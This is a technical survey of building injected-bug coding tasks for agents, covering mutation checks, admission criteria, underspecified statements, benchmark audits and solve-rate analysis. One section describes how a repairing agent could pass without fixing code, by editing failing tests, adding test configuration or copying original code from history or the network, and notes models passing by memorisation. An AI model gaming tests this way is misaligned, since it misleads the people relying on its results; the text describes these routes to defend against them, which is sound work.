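    return max(1, items // size)    # original: (items + size - 1) // size

# summary.py
def summary(items, size):
    pages = page_count(items, size)
    return f"{size} items, {pages} pages"    # original: {items} items
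```

The project has three tests, and all of them fail on the complete bug:

| Test | Complete bug | Only `paging.py` restored | Only `summary.py` restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `page_count(11, 5) == 3` | 2, fails | 3, **passes** | 2, fails |
| `summary(10, 5) == "10 items, 2 pages"` | "5 items, 2 pages", fails | "5 items, 2 pages", fails | "10 items, 2 pages", **passes** |
| `summary(11, 5) == "11 items, 3 pages"` | "5 items, 2 pages", fails | "5 items, 3 pages", fails | "11 items, 2 pages", fails |

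Restoring either file makes one test pass, so both files are necessary and the procedure keeps the bug. If the edit to `summary.py` had only renamed a variable, restoring that file would not have made any test pass, and the procedure would have rejected the bug.

Without the middle test, restoring `paging.py` alone still makes the first test pass. Restoring `summary.py` alone no longer makes any test pass, because the only remaining test of `summary` also needs the correct page count. The procedure therefore classifies `summary.py` as unnecessary and discards the bug, although an agent that repaired only `paging.py` would still fail the `summary` test.

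A builder could catch this case by applying each file's change alone to the clean code. The fault in `summary.py` then gives "5 items, 3 pages" and the test fails, so the file matters. But this approach fails when, for example, two files each reject a negative page size and the bug removes both safeguards. Removing only one changes nothing, because the other still works, so neither edit seems to matter. Inverse mutation testing shows that both edits matter, because restoring either safeguard makes the test pass. Wei and colleagues describe only the inverse version, so their system probably loses some genuine bugs in which several faults affect the same result.

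The procedure can also reject bugs made by deleting code, one of the main methods in this system. The injecting agent removes code and then adjusts other files so that the project still runs. If the procedure restores a file that calls a function deleted from another file, the program may crash, and then none of the failing tests will pass.

The procedure can also accept harmless edits. It works on whole files, so if one line in a file is harmful, any irrelevant edits in the same file go undetected. Flaky tests are a more serious problem. If a test that fails 10 percent of the time fails on the complete bug, it will pass the next run with probability 0.9, whichever file the procedure has just restored. When it passes, that file will look necessary even if the edit to it was harmless. Inverse mutation testing is therefore reliable only if the builder has already established that the failures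 repeat.

### Naming the tests that should fail

The stricter check in *SWE-growth*, which names its target tests before the injection, is a product of three factors, each 0 or 1, for a source task *t* and a bug patch *b*:

Q(t, b) = E(t) × V(t, b) × T(t, b)

- E, executability, is 1 if the clean project and its test software run and the target tests pass.
- V, validity, is 1 if the patch applies and respects the limits on what it may edit.
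- T, target failure, is 1 if the patch makes the target tests fail.

Each factor counts only if the previous ones are 1, since a failing target test in an environment that was already broken is not evidence that the edit caused the failure. Besides Q = 1, admission requires that a separate list of tests keep passing and that the edit not be "catastrophic".

If the target test is `page_count(11, 5) == 3` and the other list contains `page_count(10, 5) == 2`, the bug that drops the last page meets every condition. A missing bracket in the same file also makes the target test fail, so T is 1, but the system rejects the edit because the other test fails too. The condition on the other list can also exclude genuine bugs in code that much of the project uses, because such bugs may break tests on both lists. Whether it excludes them depends on how the builder assigns tests to the lists.

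SWE-growth starts from 101 mined tasks, each a resolved issue with tests that fail before the developer's patch and pass afterwards. It injects a new bug into the repaired project. Because the issue's tests have already detected one real fault, they are better candidates for detecting the new bug than an arbitrary test from the project.

The training penalty for the injecting model depends on how its edit fails. The penalty is 1.0 for an edit that is catastrophic or leaves the project unable to run, 0.4 for one that the system can evaluate but that breaks the rules, and zero for an otherwise valid edit that doesn't make the target tests fail. Wei and colleagues instead give the same penalty for every failed check.

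*WitnessGym* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ties the bug to a test more directly. The researchers record which functions a particular test runs, have an agent inject a bug into one of them, then rebuild the project and run the same test again. If the test still passes, the agent sees the output and tries again. They made 1,300 Java cases this way, for agents that have to demonstrate a bug rather than repair it. Choosing code that the test runs rules out many accidental failures, but a flaky test could still fail by chance, so repeated runs are still needed.

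### Protecting the tests and hiding the original code

A repeatable failure is of little use if the agent can make it disappear without repairing the code, for example by editing the failing test or by finding and copying the original code. Graders guard against edited tests by restoring the test files before they decide whether a repair counts. In Wei and colleagues' system, the grader rebuilds the buggy project, applies the agent's patch, copies the listed test files back from the original project and then runs the tests. The list has to include every test file that the injecting agent weakened, because the grader would otherwise use the weakened version.

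Restoring the test files doesn't undo everything that can affect a test run. A patch could add a configuration file that changes how the test tool behaves. Ye and colleagues made the test files read-only and flagged any attempt that added test configuration or a module that would replace the test tool. They found no such attempts.

Removing the repository's history matters at least as much for injected bugs as for mined ones. The history normally includes the version just before the injection, which is identical to the reference fix. Wei and colleagues delete the history and create a new one that contains only the buggy version. Published copies of an open-source library contain the original code, so builders also need to block network access. Liu and colleagues found that isolating an agent in this way lowered its measured success rate on a sample of mined tasks from 65 to 50 percent.

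Isolation can also break tests that need the history or the network, and even the reference fix will then fail those tests. The admission check therefore has to run under the same restrictions as the agent.

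## When the description and the code do not determine the fix

An agent that can't access the original code has to work out the repair from the task statement and the damaged project. The admission check shows only that a passing patch exists, which is almost certain for an injected bug because undoing the injection produces one. Such a patch can exist even when the statement and the repository don't give a competent reader enough information to work out everything the hidden tests require.

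### What the tests may fairly require

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, define the second claim with a thought experiment. They imagine competent developers who work in the repository and have read the task statement, but not the tests or the original fix. Each developer writes a correct repair, which has to handle the reported case and closely related inputs. The task determines the fix if and only if all of these repairs would pass the tests.

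The task has to determine how the fixed program behaves, but not how the fix is written. Restoring the original line of `page_count` and rounding up with two minus signs are different patches, but both pass any fair test. Builders can also keep the individual test cases secret, as long as the requirements behind them are public. *Relic* (2026) illustrates this with file formats. If the task statement requires support for all valid JSON files, a JSON file that the agent has never seen is a fair test, but a YAML file is not, because the statement doesn't require YAML support.

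Some requirements are fair even though the statement doesn't mention them. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, also treats a requirement as fair if it follows from the statement together with the repository's documented behaviour. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), a study of how much task statements should disclose, scores each detail by how hard it is to recover without the reference fix: 0 if the issue states it, 1 if the agent can find it in the repository, 2 if convention narrows it down, and 3 if the original developer chose it freely. A test that depends on a detail scored 3 will reject correct fixes unless the agent guesses the developer's choice.

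Suppose a hidden test requires `page_count(0, 5) == 1`, so that even an empty list has one page. An agent could learn this from several places:

| Place | What would settle the question |
| --- | --- |
| Task statement | A sentence saying that an empty list still has one page |
| Documentation | A comment in the function that promises at least one page |
| Callers | A page footer that would otherwise read "Page 1 of 0" |
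| Conventions | Similar functions, such as `row_count`, that all return at least 1 |
| Visible tests | `summary(0, 5) == "0 items, 1 pages"` |

Callers often provide less information than this. The `has_next` function from earlier returns false for the first page of an empty list whether the page count is 0 or 1, so reading it wouldn't show which count is correct.

### Deleting code can delete the record of what it did

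A mined task starts from code that doesn't yet behave as required, so the agent relies heavily on the issue. An injected bug starts from code that did behave as required, and the damage may leave most of that evidence in place or none of it. Compare two ways of breaking `page_count`:

```python
# The rounding is wrong
def page_count(items, size):
    return max(1, items // size)

# The body is gone
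def page_count(items, size):
    raise NotImplementedError
```

Suppose the statement for both bugs is that eleven items at five per page should fill three pages, and the hidden tests are `page_count(11, 5) == 3` and `page_count(0, 5) == 1`. In the first version, `max(1, ...)` is still in the code. An agent that corrects the rounding will normally leave it there, and both tests pass. In the second version, an agent might write this:

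```python
def page_count(items, size):
    return (items + size - 1) // size
```

It returns 3 for eleven items and 0 for an empty list. Zero is a reasonable page count for an empty list, but the hidden test rejects it. The admission check accepts both tasks because restoring the original line makes both tests pass.

SWE-smith's rewriting method, which hides the original function from the model, can create the same problem less visibly. A test may fail on the rewritten function because the model made a mistake or because the documentation didn't determine the behaviour. In the second case, the "bug" is a reasonable implementation. For example, a model that rewrites `page_count` from the comment "Return the number of pages" could easily produce the version that returns 0. The resulting task is fair only if the statement adds the missing detail. The method's yield doesn't separate the two cases.

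Large deletions are more likely to leave the fix undetermined. In the self-play system of Wei and colleagues, the edits that keep a project running after a deletion can also remove the deleted code's callers, and with them any information about what that code did. Deleting the repository's history and blocking published copies of the library are sensible precautions, but they mean the statement has to include even more detail.

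### How builders write the statement

Yang and colleagues generate SWE-smith's problem statements by giving a model the injected change and the code of only one failing test, picked at random. They ask the model for text in the style of a GitHub issue, including code based on that test that reproduces the bug. Each statement costs about 2.5 cents. Chen and colleagues use nearly the same method for SWE-at-Scale but add two demonstrations.

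Choosing a single test matters because most of these bugs break several. If the chosen test for the deleted `page_count` uses eleven items, the model may write a clear report about that case and leave out the empty list. The deleted lines it is given include `max(1, ...)`, but it has to infer that the report should mention this detail. The risk is greatest for SWE-smith's combined bugs, which may involve several unrelated faults. To be sure that nothing is missing, a builder would have to compare the finished statement with every failing test.

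Some builders of larger tasks divide the statement into parts. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop a feature in stages, has a model read the reference patch and the fail-to-pass tests and write two documents. One describes the required behaviour, and the other is a contract that lists the names, signatures, constants and error messages needed to use the feature. *GameEngineBench* (2026) is closer to bug injection, because its builders remove a working feature from a video-game project and ask the agent to restore it. Their task statements describe the feature's externally observable behaviour and leave the implementation open.

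Wei and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the repairing agent test code instead of a written statement. If that code includes `page_count(0, 5) == 1`, the agent does not have to guess the intended behavior. They also point out that good written issues are scarce compared with the number of bugs a model can inject. However, the agent gets no practice in interpreting vague bug reports, which is much of the work in real maintenance.

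### Audits of mined benchmarks

The best evidence about how often tasks fail to determine the fix comes from mined benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after three engineers reviewed each candidate for unclear issues and unfair tests.

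The new audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the tasks:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Tests enforce a particular implementation ("narrow" tests) | 35.5% |
| Tests check functionality that the statement doesn't mention ("wide" tests) | 18.8% |
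| Other | 5.1% |

The task pylint-4551 is an example of narrow tests. Pylint is a tool that checks Python code, and the issue asks for its diagrams to show the types programmers declared. The developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, which the issue doesn't mention. A fix that does the same work elsewhere fails with an import error before the tests check its behavior.

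The task sympy-18199, from a mathematics library, has wide tests, which check behavior that the task statement doesn't describe. The original pull request fixed three separate problems with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, but the statement describes only one, a missing root of zero. Models often fixed this problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4 percent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing. The audit found flaws in 82 of 138 tasks, so at least 16 percent of all 500 tasks are flawed. The audit didn't cover the other 362.

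Aggarwal and Hu used two language models as judges to estimate how many of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified have overly strict tests. Each judge read a task's statement and fail-to-pass tests, listed what the tests require, and looked for a reasonable fix that would fail them. They flagged a task only if both judges reported such a fix. On tasks that earlier audits had labelled, this method caught 89 percent of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the sound ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23 percent).

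One flagged Django task is to stop a form for choosing dates from crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0". An agent could reasonably return the submitted values instead, as the form already does for other invalid dates, but that fix would fail the test.

The 30 best submissions to the benchmark solved an average of 31 percent of the flagged tasks and 88 percent of the others. Flagged tasks might be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests and then regraded patches that had failed. Of the 2,186 failed patches for flagged tasks, 61 percent passed. Loosening tests can also let wrong patches through. When they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 percent of the failed patches passed. The difference suggests that many of the failed patches for flagged tasks were correct, though not necessarily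 all 61 percent.

These judges don't have access to the repository. This seems to do little harm on SWE-bench Verified, given the low rate of false alarms, but it would matter more for injected bugs, where the surviving code is often the best evidence of what the tests require. A judge that reads only the statement would flag the `page_count` task with the rounding bug, even though the agent can still find `max(1, ...)` in the code.

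Model judges also need careful instructions. When Aggarwal and Hu replaced their instructions with a single paragraph, their method caught 72 percent of the faulty tasks in their development set, down from 81 percent. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes a Django task whose test requires the exact wording of a warning that the task statement never gives. Human reviewers rated the tests inadequate, but a language model rated them adequate until it received guidance drawn from earlier human reviews.

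### SWE-Bench Pro and its repair

In February, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro*. For each problem in it, an engineer clarified the description, removed ambiguous tests and confirmed that the problem was solvable. The problem statements also list requirements and describe new functions and classes, which should prevent failures like the one in pylint-4551.

OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July, after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents with access to the repositories then examined these in several passes, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The ag
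 and researcher review classified 200 tasks as broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark), and the engineers classified 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI summarises these results as about 30 percent.

Not all of these tasks reject correct fixes. OpenAI's categories include overly strict tests and underspecified prompts, which it previously called narrow and wide tests, but also misleading prompts and tests that are too weak. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark. On the other hand, nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. Aggarwal and Hu checked all the tasks, but only for overly strict tests, and flagged 35 percent.

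Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, revised the benchmark in October. They kept 642 of the 731 tasks, repaired 391 of those and discarded 89. More than half of the repairs, 228, concerned the grading software or the environment. The others were mostly cases of a requirement that the tests enforced and the instructions left out:

| Main problem | Repaired | Discarded |
| --- | --- | --- |
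| Grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Unstated requirement | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions reveal the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests are too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

In one task from the security scanner vuls, the instructions were to use an application's folder name when no other name was available. Two agents did so and reported `Sample.app`. The test required `Sample`, because the original developer's code also removed the `.app` ending. Dan and colleagues repaired the task by adding this step to the instructions.

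When an engineer edited a task's instructions in response to a reported fault, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference fix had to implement the new instructions and pass the hidden tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4 percent of the revised tasks, so at most four of the 642 have tests that no agent can pass. But this solve rate is limited evidence that the tests are fair, because Dan and colleagues had used the same model's failures to find faulty tasks, and a model can also pass an unfair test by making the choice the test requires.

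### What a solve rate can and cannot reveal

A model can also pass an unfair test because it has memorized the original code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, needs a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the task statement doesn't explicitly require. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

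Injected bugs should be at least as vulnerable to this effect, because the reference fix is a library's published code, which the model may have seen many times in training. An agent working on a real pagination library could restore `max(1, ...)` from memory, which would make an unfair task appear fair. Training on such tasks could then reward the model for remembering code rather than reasoning about it.

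A low solve rate is equally ambiguous. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes a benchmark with 4,404 written specifications. Three reviewing models from different families had to agree that each specification gives a competent engineer all the public behaviour the hidden tests require, without dictating the internal design. They accepted 575 specifications that no agent had solved from the text alone. These tasks may be hard but fair. However, the reviewers had read the hidden tests, so they may have considered some details obvious that an agent could not infer from the text.

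### Leaking the answer or leaving out a requirement

The simplest remedy for a missing requirement is to add it to the statement. For mined training tasks, Zhang and colleagues first run the tests to confirm that they reject an alternative fix, then append a list of requirements to the statement. But a model that writes statements from the reference fix can easily include too much, and a statement that contains everything in the fix leaves the agent little to work out.

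*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* measures the effect of disclosing different amounts. One experiment uses 68 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro in which the solution and the tests share at least one new name. Three models attempted each task once per condition, with these percentages solved:

| Added to the issue | GPT 5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 55.9 | 10.3 | 2.9 |
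| The shared names | 54.4 | 22.1 | 10.3 |
| Names, kinds, file locations and signatures | 73.5 | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| The same, plus descriptions of behaviour | 57.4 | 27.9 | 23.5 |

GPT 5.6 Luna solved 38 of the 68 tasks without any of the added information. A model may infer an unstated name from the project's conventions or remember it, so an audit that counted every task with an unstated name as impossible would exaggerate the problem. Still, all three models did better when given names and signatures, so many failures probably resulted from not knowing how the tests would call the new code.

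The last row is harder to interpret. Luna solved 11 fewer tasks with the fullest description than with names and signatures. This may be chance, since each task was attempted only once, or long hints may distract the model. In another run, with the same kinds of information in a different layout, DeepSeek solved 72.1 percent of the tasks, compared with 27.9 percent. The evidence that signatures help is stronger than the evidence on how much descriptions add.

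A higher solve rate also doesn't show why a hint helped. In one task, the short hint contains the name, file and parameters of a function that chooses a language setting. The full hint is thirteen times as long and specifies the shell command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise. A model that judged the hints found none of the solution in names and signatures, but a substantial amount in the longest descriptions.

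It scored file locations zero for revealing the solution and higher for directing the agent's work. Disclosing a file location is a modest concern when the task is to add a feature, but for an injected bug it could give away much of the answer, because finding the fault is often harder than correcting it.

The study proposes disclosing only names that the solution defines and the tests use, or the reverse. Across 131 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, this selected 1.2 names per task, compared with 17.2 for a scheme modelled on the benchmark's own. Luna solved 91 tasks with the shorter list, 95 with the longer one and 77 with no names. The restriction hurt the two weaker models more. DeepSeek solved 17 tasks with the shorter list and 29 with the longer one, while MiniMax solved 20 and 29.

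Dan and colleagues apply a similar principle to behaviour. If the reference fix adds behaviour that a hidden test checks, the instructions must describe that behaviour, but not how the fix achieves it. One set of instructions, for the email program Tutanota, named the function and the error-handling block that the agent should change. The repaired version states which error the program should raise when decryption fails. Dan and colleagues discard a task if a test depends on how the original developer happened to write the code, because stating that requirement would give away the solution.

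Engineers don't always agree on when a task's instructions reveal too much. They rejected the reported fault in 45 tasks, and 26 of those reports had alleged this problem. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a collection of 202 tasks in less common programming languages, takes a stricter approach, using an auditing agent that blanked out implementation hints in 56 of the task statements.

Its builders also sometimes changed the tests instead of the statement. In one Erlang task, the tests required a particular internal representation of a piece of text, which the statement had not specified. After the builders removed this constraint, the three patches that had failed now passed, and the tests still required the text itself to be exactly right. Dan and colleagues refused to edit tests to match the instructions, which avoids accidentally weakening the tests but loses more tasks.

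### How far the findings carry over to injected bugs

The percentages from mined benchmarks shouldn't be applied directly to injected bugs, since they differ widely even between mined collections. Liu and colleagues found that 1,233 of 17,861 mined training tasks (7 percent) had tests that required something not mentioned in the issue. This is far below the rates for the two benchmarks.

Individual flaws carry over to synthetic tasks more predictably. The problem in pylint-4551 is mainly a risk for tasks made by removing a whole feature. The problem in sympy-18199 has a close parallel in tasks that combine several bugs, if the statement describes only one bug and the tests check several. Arbitrary values such as "0-0-0" are a risk whenever the injection deletes the line that contains them.

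The model that writes the statement has seen the original code, so its statements should omit necessary details less often than those in mined tasks, at least for small changes, but should reveal the fix more often.

Builders can find missing names automatically by scanning for identifiers that the tests use and the specifications omit, as FeatureArc does. For an injected bug, the scan should also search the damaged repository, so that it reports only names missing from both the specification and the repository. It would detect that a deletion had removed every visible mention of `page_count`, but not that an empty list needs one page, because the missing detail is a value and the number 1 appears all over the code.

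When a check finds a gap, the builder of synthetic tasks has cheaper options than the maintainer of a mined benchmark. A new problem statement costs a few cents, and if stating the missing detail would give away the repair, the builder can discard the task and inject another bug.

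## Testing solvability with repair attempts and alternative fixes

Running code gives firmer evidence that a task is solvable than comparing its statement with the tests, because a reader can overlook a requirement that the statement omits. A builder can let agents attempt the repair and count how often they pass, or write a correct fix that differs from the original code and see whether the tests reject it.

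### What it means when every attempt fails

The share of an agent's attempts at a task that pass its tests is the solve rate. A success shows that the agent could get from the statement and the damaged code to a passing patch. A run of failures shows much less. If an agent's true solve rate on a task is p and its attempts are independent, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ:

| True solve rate | 4 attempts all fail | 8 attempts all fail | 24 attempts all fail |
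| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 29% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 8% |
| 25% | 32% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% | almost never |

Eight attempts is a common budget in reinforcement learning. An agent with a 10 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail all eight 43 percent of the time, and an agent with a 25 percent chance will fail all eight 10 percent of the time. Eight failures are therefore not enough to tell an impossible task from a moderately hard one. The solve rate also depends on the agent, and a better one might solve the same task every time.

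Difficulty and bad luck don't explain every unsolved task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen team, compares solve rates with the verdicts of an automated judge that explores each repository and checks whether the instructions are clear and the tests match them. Mined tasks that one of the team's models never solved failed this quality check at a much higher rate than those it often solved.

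Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, show how far the statement alone can move the solve rate. In their system, a model starts from a real project and writes the statement, the reference fix and the hidden tests. One of their tasks concerns a function that finds the narrowest interval containing a given share of the data. They kept the code, tests and reference fix the same and changed only the statement:

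| What the statement contains | Length in characters | Solve rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The required behaviour, but not whether values at the ends of the interval count, or how to measure its width | 1,883 | 0% |
| The same, with both details settled | 2,398 | 50% |
| The class, the method, an input that crashes and the resulting error | 403 | 100% |

An agent given the first statement might have looked incapable only because the statement lacked two definitions. The statement for an injected bug can omit such definitions just as easily, although these tasks don't come from injected bugs.

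For most of training, Kim and colleagues revised or discarded tasks to reach a solve rate of 50 percent, because a model learns most from a mix of successes and failures. In this example, they reached that rate by making the task statement more precise. A vague statement could also produce a 50 percent solve rate if half the attempts happened to guess the missing detail.

### Trying a stronger model

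If one agent never solves a task, a builder can give the task to a stronger agent. *SWE-growth* does this for injected bugs. The student, which is the model in training, attempts each bug four times. A stronger model, called the teacher, then gets four attempts at each bug the student has not fully solved. The teacher stays unchanged throughout training.

In a preliminary experiment with 63 injected bugs, the student failed all four attempts on 47. The teacher solved 17 of these 47 at least once and nine at least twice, so at least 36 percent of the tasks the student never solved were solvable. The other 30 may have been too hard for the teacher, or their tests may have required something it couldn't know.

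SWE-growth uses a teacher's repairs as training examples only if at least two of four attempts succeed. This rule guards against a single lucky pass, but it is noisy. A teacher with a true solve rate of 50 percent misses the threshold 31 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 25 percent misses it 74 percent of the time. SWE-growth acknowledges that one attempt can change whether a task qualifies, and that the rule may exclude tasks the student could have learned in another way.

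The teacher doesn't have to be better than the student overall. Another teacher solved slightly fewer benchmark tasks than the student (192 of 731, against 199) but still fixed some bugs that the student always failed to fix. For checking solvability, a model with different strengths may be as useful as one with a higher score.

### Rewarding the injector for difficult but solvable bugs

A solve rate can also guide the model that creates the bugs. In the self-play system of Wei and colleagues, the injecting agent's reward depends on the solve rate s over the repairing agent's attempts, typically eight:

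- −1 if the bug fails the consistency checks
- −α if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − (1 + α)s otherwise

With α set to 0.8, a bug with a solve rate of s = 0.1 earns 1 − 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.82, and one with s = 0.5 earns 0.10. A valid bug that the repairing agent always or never solves earns −0.8, slightly more than an invalid one. The formula therefore appears to reward the injecting agent most for bugs that are almost, but not quite, impossible to solve.

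Eight attempts can't measure such small rates, and this changes the incentive. With eight attempts, a bug whose true solve rate is 10 percent has a 43 percent chance of scoring zero and earning −0.8. Averaging over all possible outcomes gives an expected reward of

1 − (1 + α)(p + (1 − p)⁸)

for a true solve rate p, which works out as follows:

| True solve rate | Reward if s were exactly this rate | Expected reward with eight attempts |
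| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | −0.62 | −0.62 |

The expected reward peaks at a true solve rate of about 0.26, whatever the value of α. Wei and colleagues put the best target at around 0.2. The small sample therefore discourages the injecting agent from creating bugs that are nearly impossible to fix.

Wei and colleagues also trained a version without solve-rate feedback, in which the injecting agent earned 1 for any bug that passed the consistency checks and −1 for any other. Averaged over 1,231 benchmark tasks, the version with the feedback did only slightly better, a difference they call largely negligible. They suggest that the injecting agent can't learn enough from a single noisy number about what made a bug hard. Their repairing agent also receives test code as its specification, so missing requirements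 should be less common than with written statements, leaving fewer unsolvable bugs to penalize.

SWE-growth found a larger effect on the bugs themselves. It rewards the injecting model when a valid bug qualifies for the student's training, which usually requires the teacher to do better than the student. After training with this reward, the teacher solved 60 percent of the new bugs in all four attempts, up from 39 percent. But the share that the student always solved also rose, from 9 to 24 percent, and those bugs are useless for reinforcement learning. Easier bugs may explain part of the change.

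### Reading the failed attempts

Reading failed patches provides more information than counting them. Dan and colleagues ran four combinations of model and agent software on every task in SWE-Bench Pro. A model then read each failed attempt, including the patch and test output, and decided whether the agent or the task was at fault. It flagged a task if the tests had rejected a patch that followed a reasonable reading of the instructions.

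This procedure flagged 54 tasks. Another audit, which compared the instructions with the tests and the reference fix without running anything, had missed 39 of them. The failed patches revealed ambiguities that were hard to spot by reading. However, this method works only if an agent happens to choose the alternative that the tests reject.

### Writing a fix that the tests may reject

A witness fix is a patch written to be that alternative. It follows the statement but differs from the reference fix in some detail that the tests check. The earlier repair of `page_count` that returns 0 for an empty list, where a hidden test requires 1, would serve as one. Running the tests shows that they reject this patch, but its correctness depends on what the statement and the repository specify about empty lists. If neither specifies the result, the rejection is a false negative.

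Zhang and colleagues used witness fixes to audit SWE-Gym, a training collection of 2,438 tasks mined from 11 Python projects. They first removed tasks with faults such as broken environments, flaky tests or misleading statements. Two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, then judged the remaining tasks as follows:

1. Both models examine every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests and decide whether it could reject a correct fix. They see the statement, the tests, the reference fix and the relevant code, but not the solve rate.
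2. If neither model finds or suspects a problem, the task passes without any further run.
3. Otherwise, each model works as an agent, writes a witness fix that differs in the suspicious detail, and runs the tests on it.
4. If both models were confident that the tests reject correct fixes, each judges only its own witness. If they disagreed or were unsure, each reviews the other's witness and they debate the case once.
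5. The task receives a false-negative verdict if a suspicious assertion rejects a witness that its author still considers reasonable.

Of the 2,001 tasks the models judged, 1,091 (55 percent) received a false-negative verdict. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts, and only one upheld the other 128. Review and debate cleared 171 of the 374 tasks that went through them, so the models sometimes dropped their initial suspicions.

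About half of the verdicts involve behaviour that isn't requested in the issue. One example is a task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. The issue is a request for one function to return its results in pages, but the tests require the same of a second function. Both witnesses changed only the function in the issue, and both failed. The 9-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues planned to train never solved this task.

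### How the verdicts compare with solve rates

Zhang and colleagues ran that model eight times on each task. They then drew a training sample of 512 tasks, leaving out any that the model always solved:

| Result of eight attempts | Tasks in the sample | Tasks whose tests reject correct fixes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never solved | 77 | 57 (74%) |
| Solved one to seven times | 435 | 85 (20%) |

These counts exclude tasks that the audit later repaired. Including them as faulty raises the shares to 83 and 28 percent. The contrast also appears in the larger pool that the sample came from, where human annotators in an earlier study flagged 61 percent of the never-solved tasks and 21 percent of the others.

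More repair attempts make it easier to tell hard tasks from faulty ones. Zhang and colleagues gave the model 16 more attempts at the unsolved tasks in the larger pool, with a bigger budget for each. The tests rejected correct fixes in 79 percent of the tasks that stayed unsolved and in 34 percent of those the model now solved at least once.

But the sometimes-solved group contains more faulty tasks in total, 85 against 57. An agent can solve a faulty task by guessing or remembering what the tests want. One pandas issue asks for a warning about an outdated kind of input, without giving the wording. The tests require the original developers' exact sentences, and the model matched them in two of eight attempts. A builder who accepted every task with at least one success would keep this one. (A success can also come from a wrong patch that the tests fail to catch, a common problem in the same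 collection.)

### How reliable the verdicts are

Two of the researchers checked a sample of assertions themselves, without knowing the audit's verdicts. They called an assertion open if neither the statement nor the repository settled what the test requires. Both called 33 of 45 suspicious assertions open (all eight from never-solved tasks and 25 of the 37 from sometimes-solved tasks). Among 30 comparison assertions from tasks that had passed the audit, one researcher called three open and the other called one.

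The audit therefore seems more reliable for never-solved tasks than for the rest, though eight assertions are a small sample and the people checking them had helped design the audit. If roughly a third of the verdicts on sometimes-solved tasks are too harsh, the 20 percent figure should be somewhat lower, which would widen the gap with never-solved tasks. The audit also seems to miss few faults. When Zhang and colleagues wrote witnesses for 79 randomly chosen tasks that had passed, only two received a false-negative verdict, and one of those verdicts was contested.

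The test runs rule out some mistakes, such as accepting a witness that fails because it is broken in other ways. 98 percent of the witnesses passed every pass-to-pass test, and 92 percent also passed every fail-to-pass test that contained no suspicious assertion, so most differed little from a passing patch except in the disputed detail.

Running tests cannot settle whether the disputed detail was a fair requirement. In a task from MONAI, a medical-imaging library, the issue describes a function that adds an unwanted dimension to zero-dimensional arrays, then explains the underlying cause and demonstrates it on the plain number 2. The hidden test checks both arrays and a plain number, so a patch that handles only arrays fails. One model argued that the issue was only about arrays, while the other argued that anyone who read the explanation should have fixed both. Zhang and colleagues recorded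 the verdict as contested and, after an attempted repair, removed the task.

A witness also doesn't show how often a real agent would choose the rejected alternative. Its author has seen the tests and is trying to fail them, so it may rely on a reading of the task that few programmers would choose. If a competent agent solves the task in seven of eight attempts, a far-fetched witness probably matters little for training, but repeated failures at the disputed assertion suggest that the missing detail is a real obstacle.

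Liu and colleagues ran a similar check on three other mined collections. Their auditing agent wrote alternative patches and graded them with the same software that assigns rewards in training. The 7 percent mentioned earlier includes only tasks whose issues the agent rewrote to include what the tests require. The agent rejected another 4,028 tasks because the tests were too restrictive or checked something else, which brings the share to about 29 percent. This is well below 55 percent, but the collections and auditing models differed, and Zhang and colleagues count a task as faulty if even one assertion rejects a reasonable fix.

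### Repairing the statement

Once a witness reveals the missing requirement, a builder can add it to the statement. Zhang and colleagues attempted this for 588 tasks and accepted 184 repairs. They skipped tasks that the model already solved every time and tasks that no addition could fix, such as those where a test called a private function by name.

The added requirements can't include file paths or private names, and each must correspond to a suspicious assertion. Two models check that the additions don't give away the solution. If several attempts at the repaired task still fail the same assertion in the same way, the models debate one of those patches too. Finally, the task goes through the whole audit again. Most of the rejected repairs failed before this last stage.

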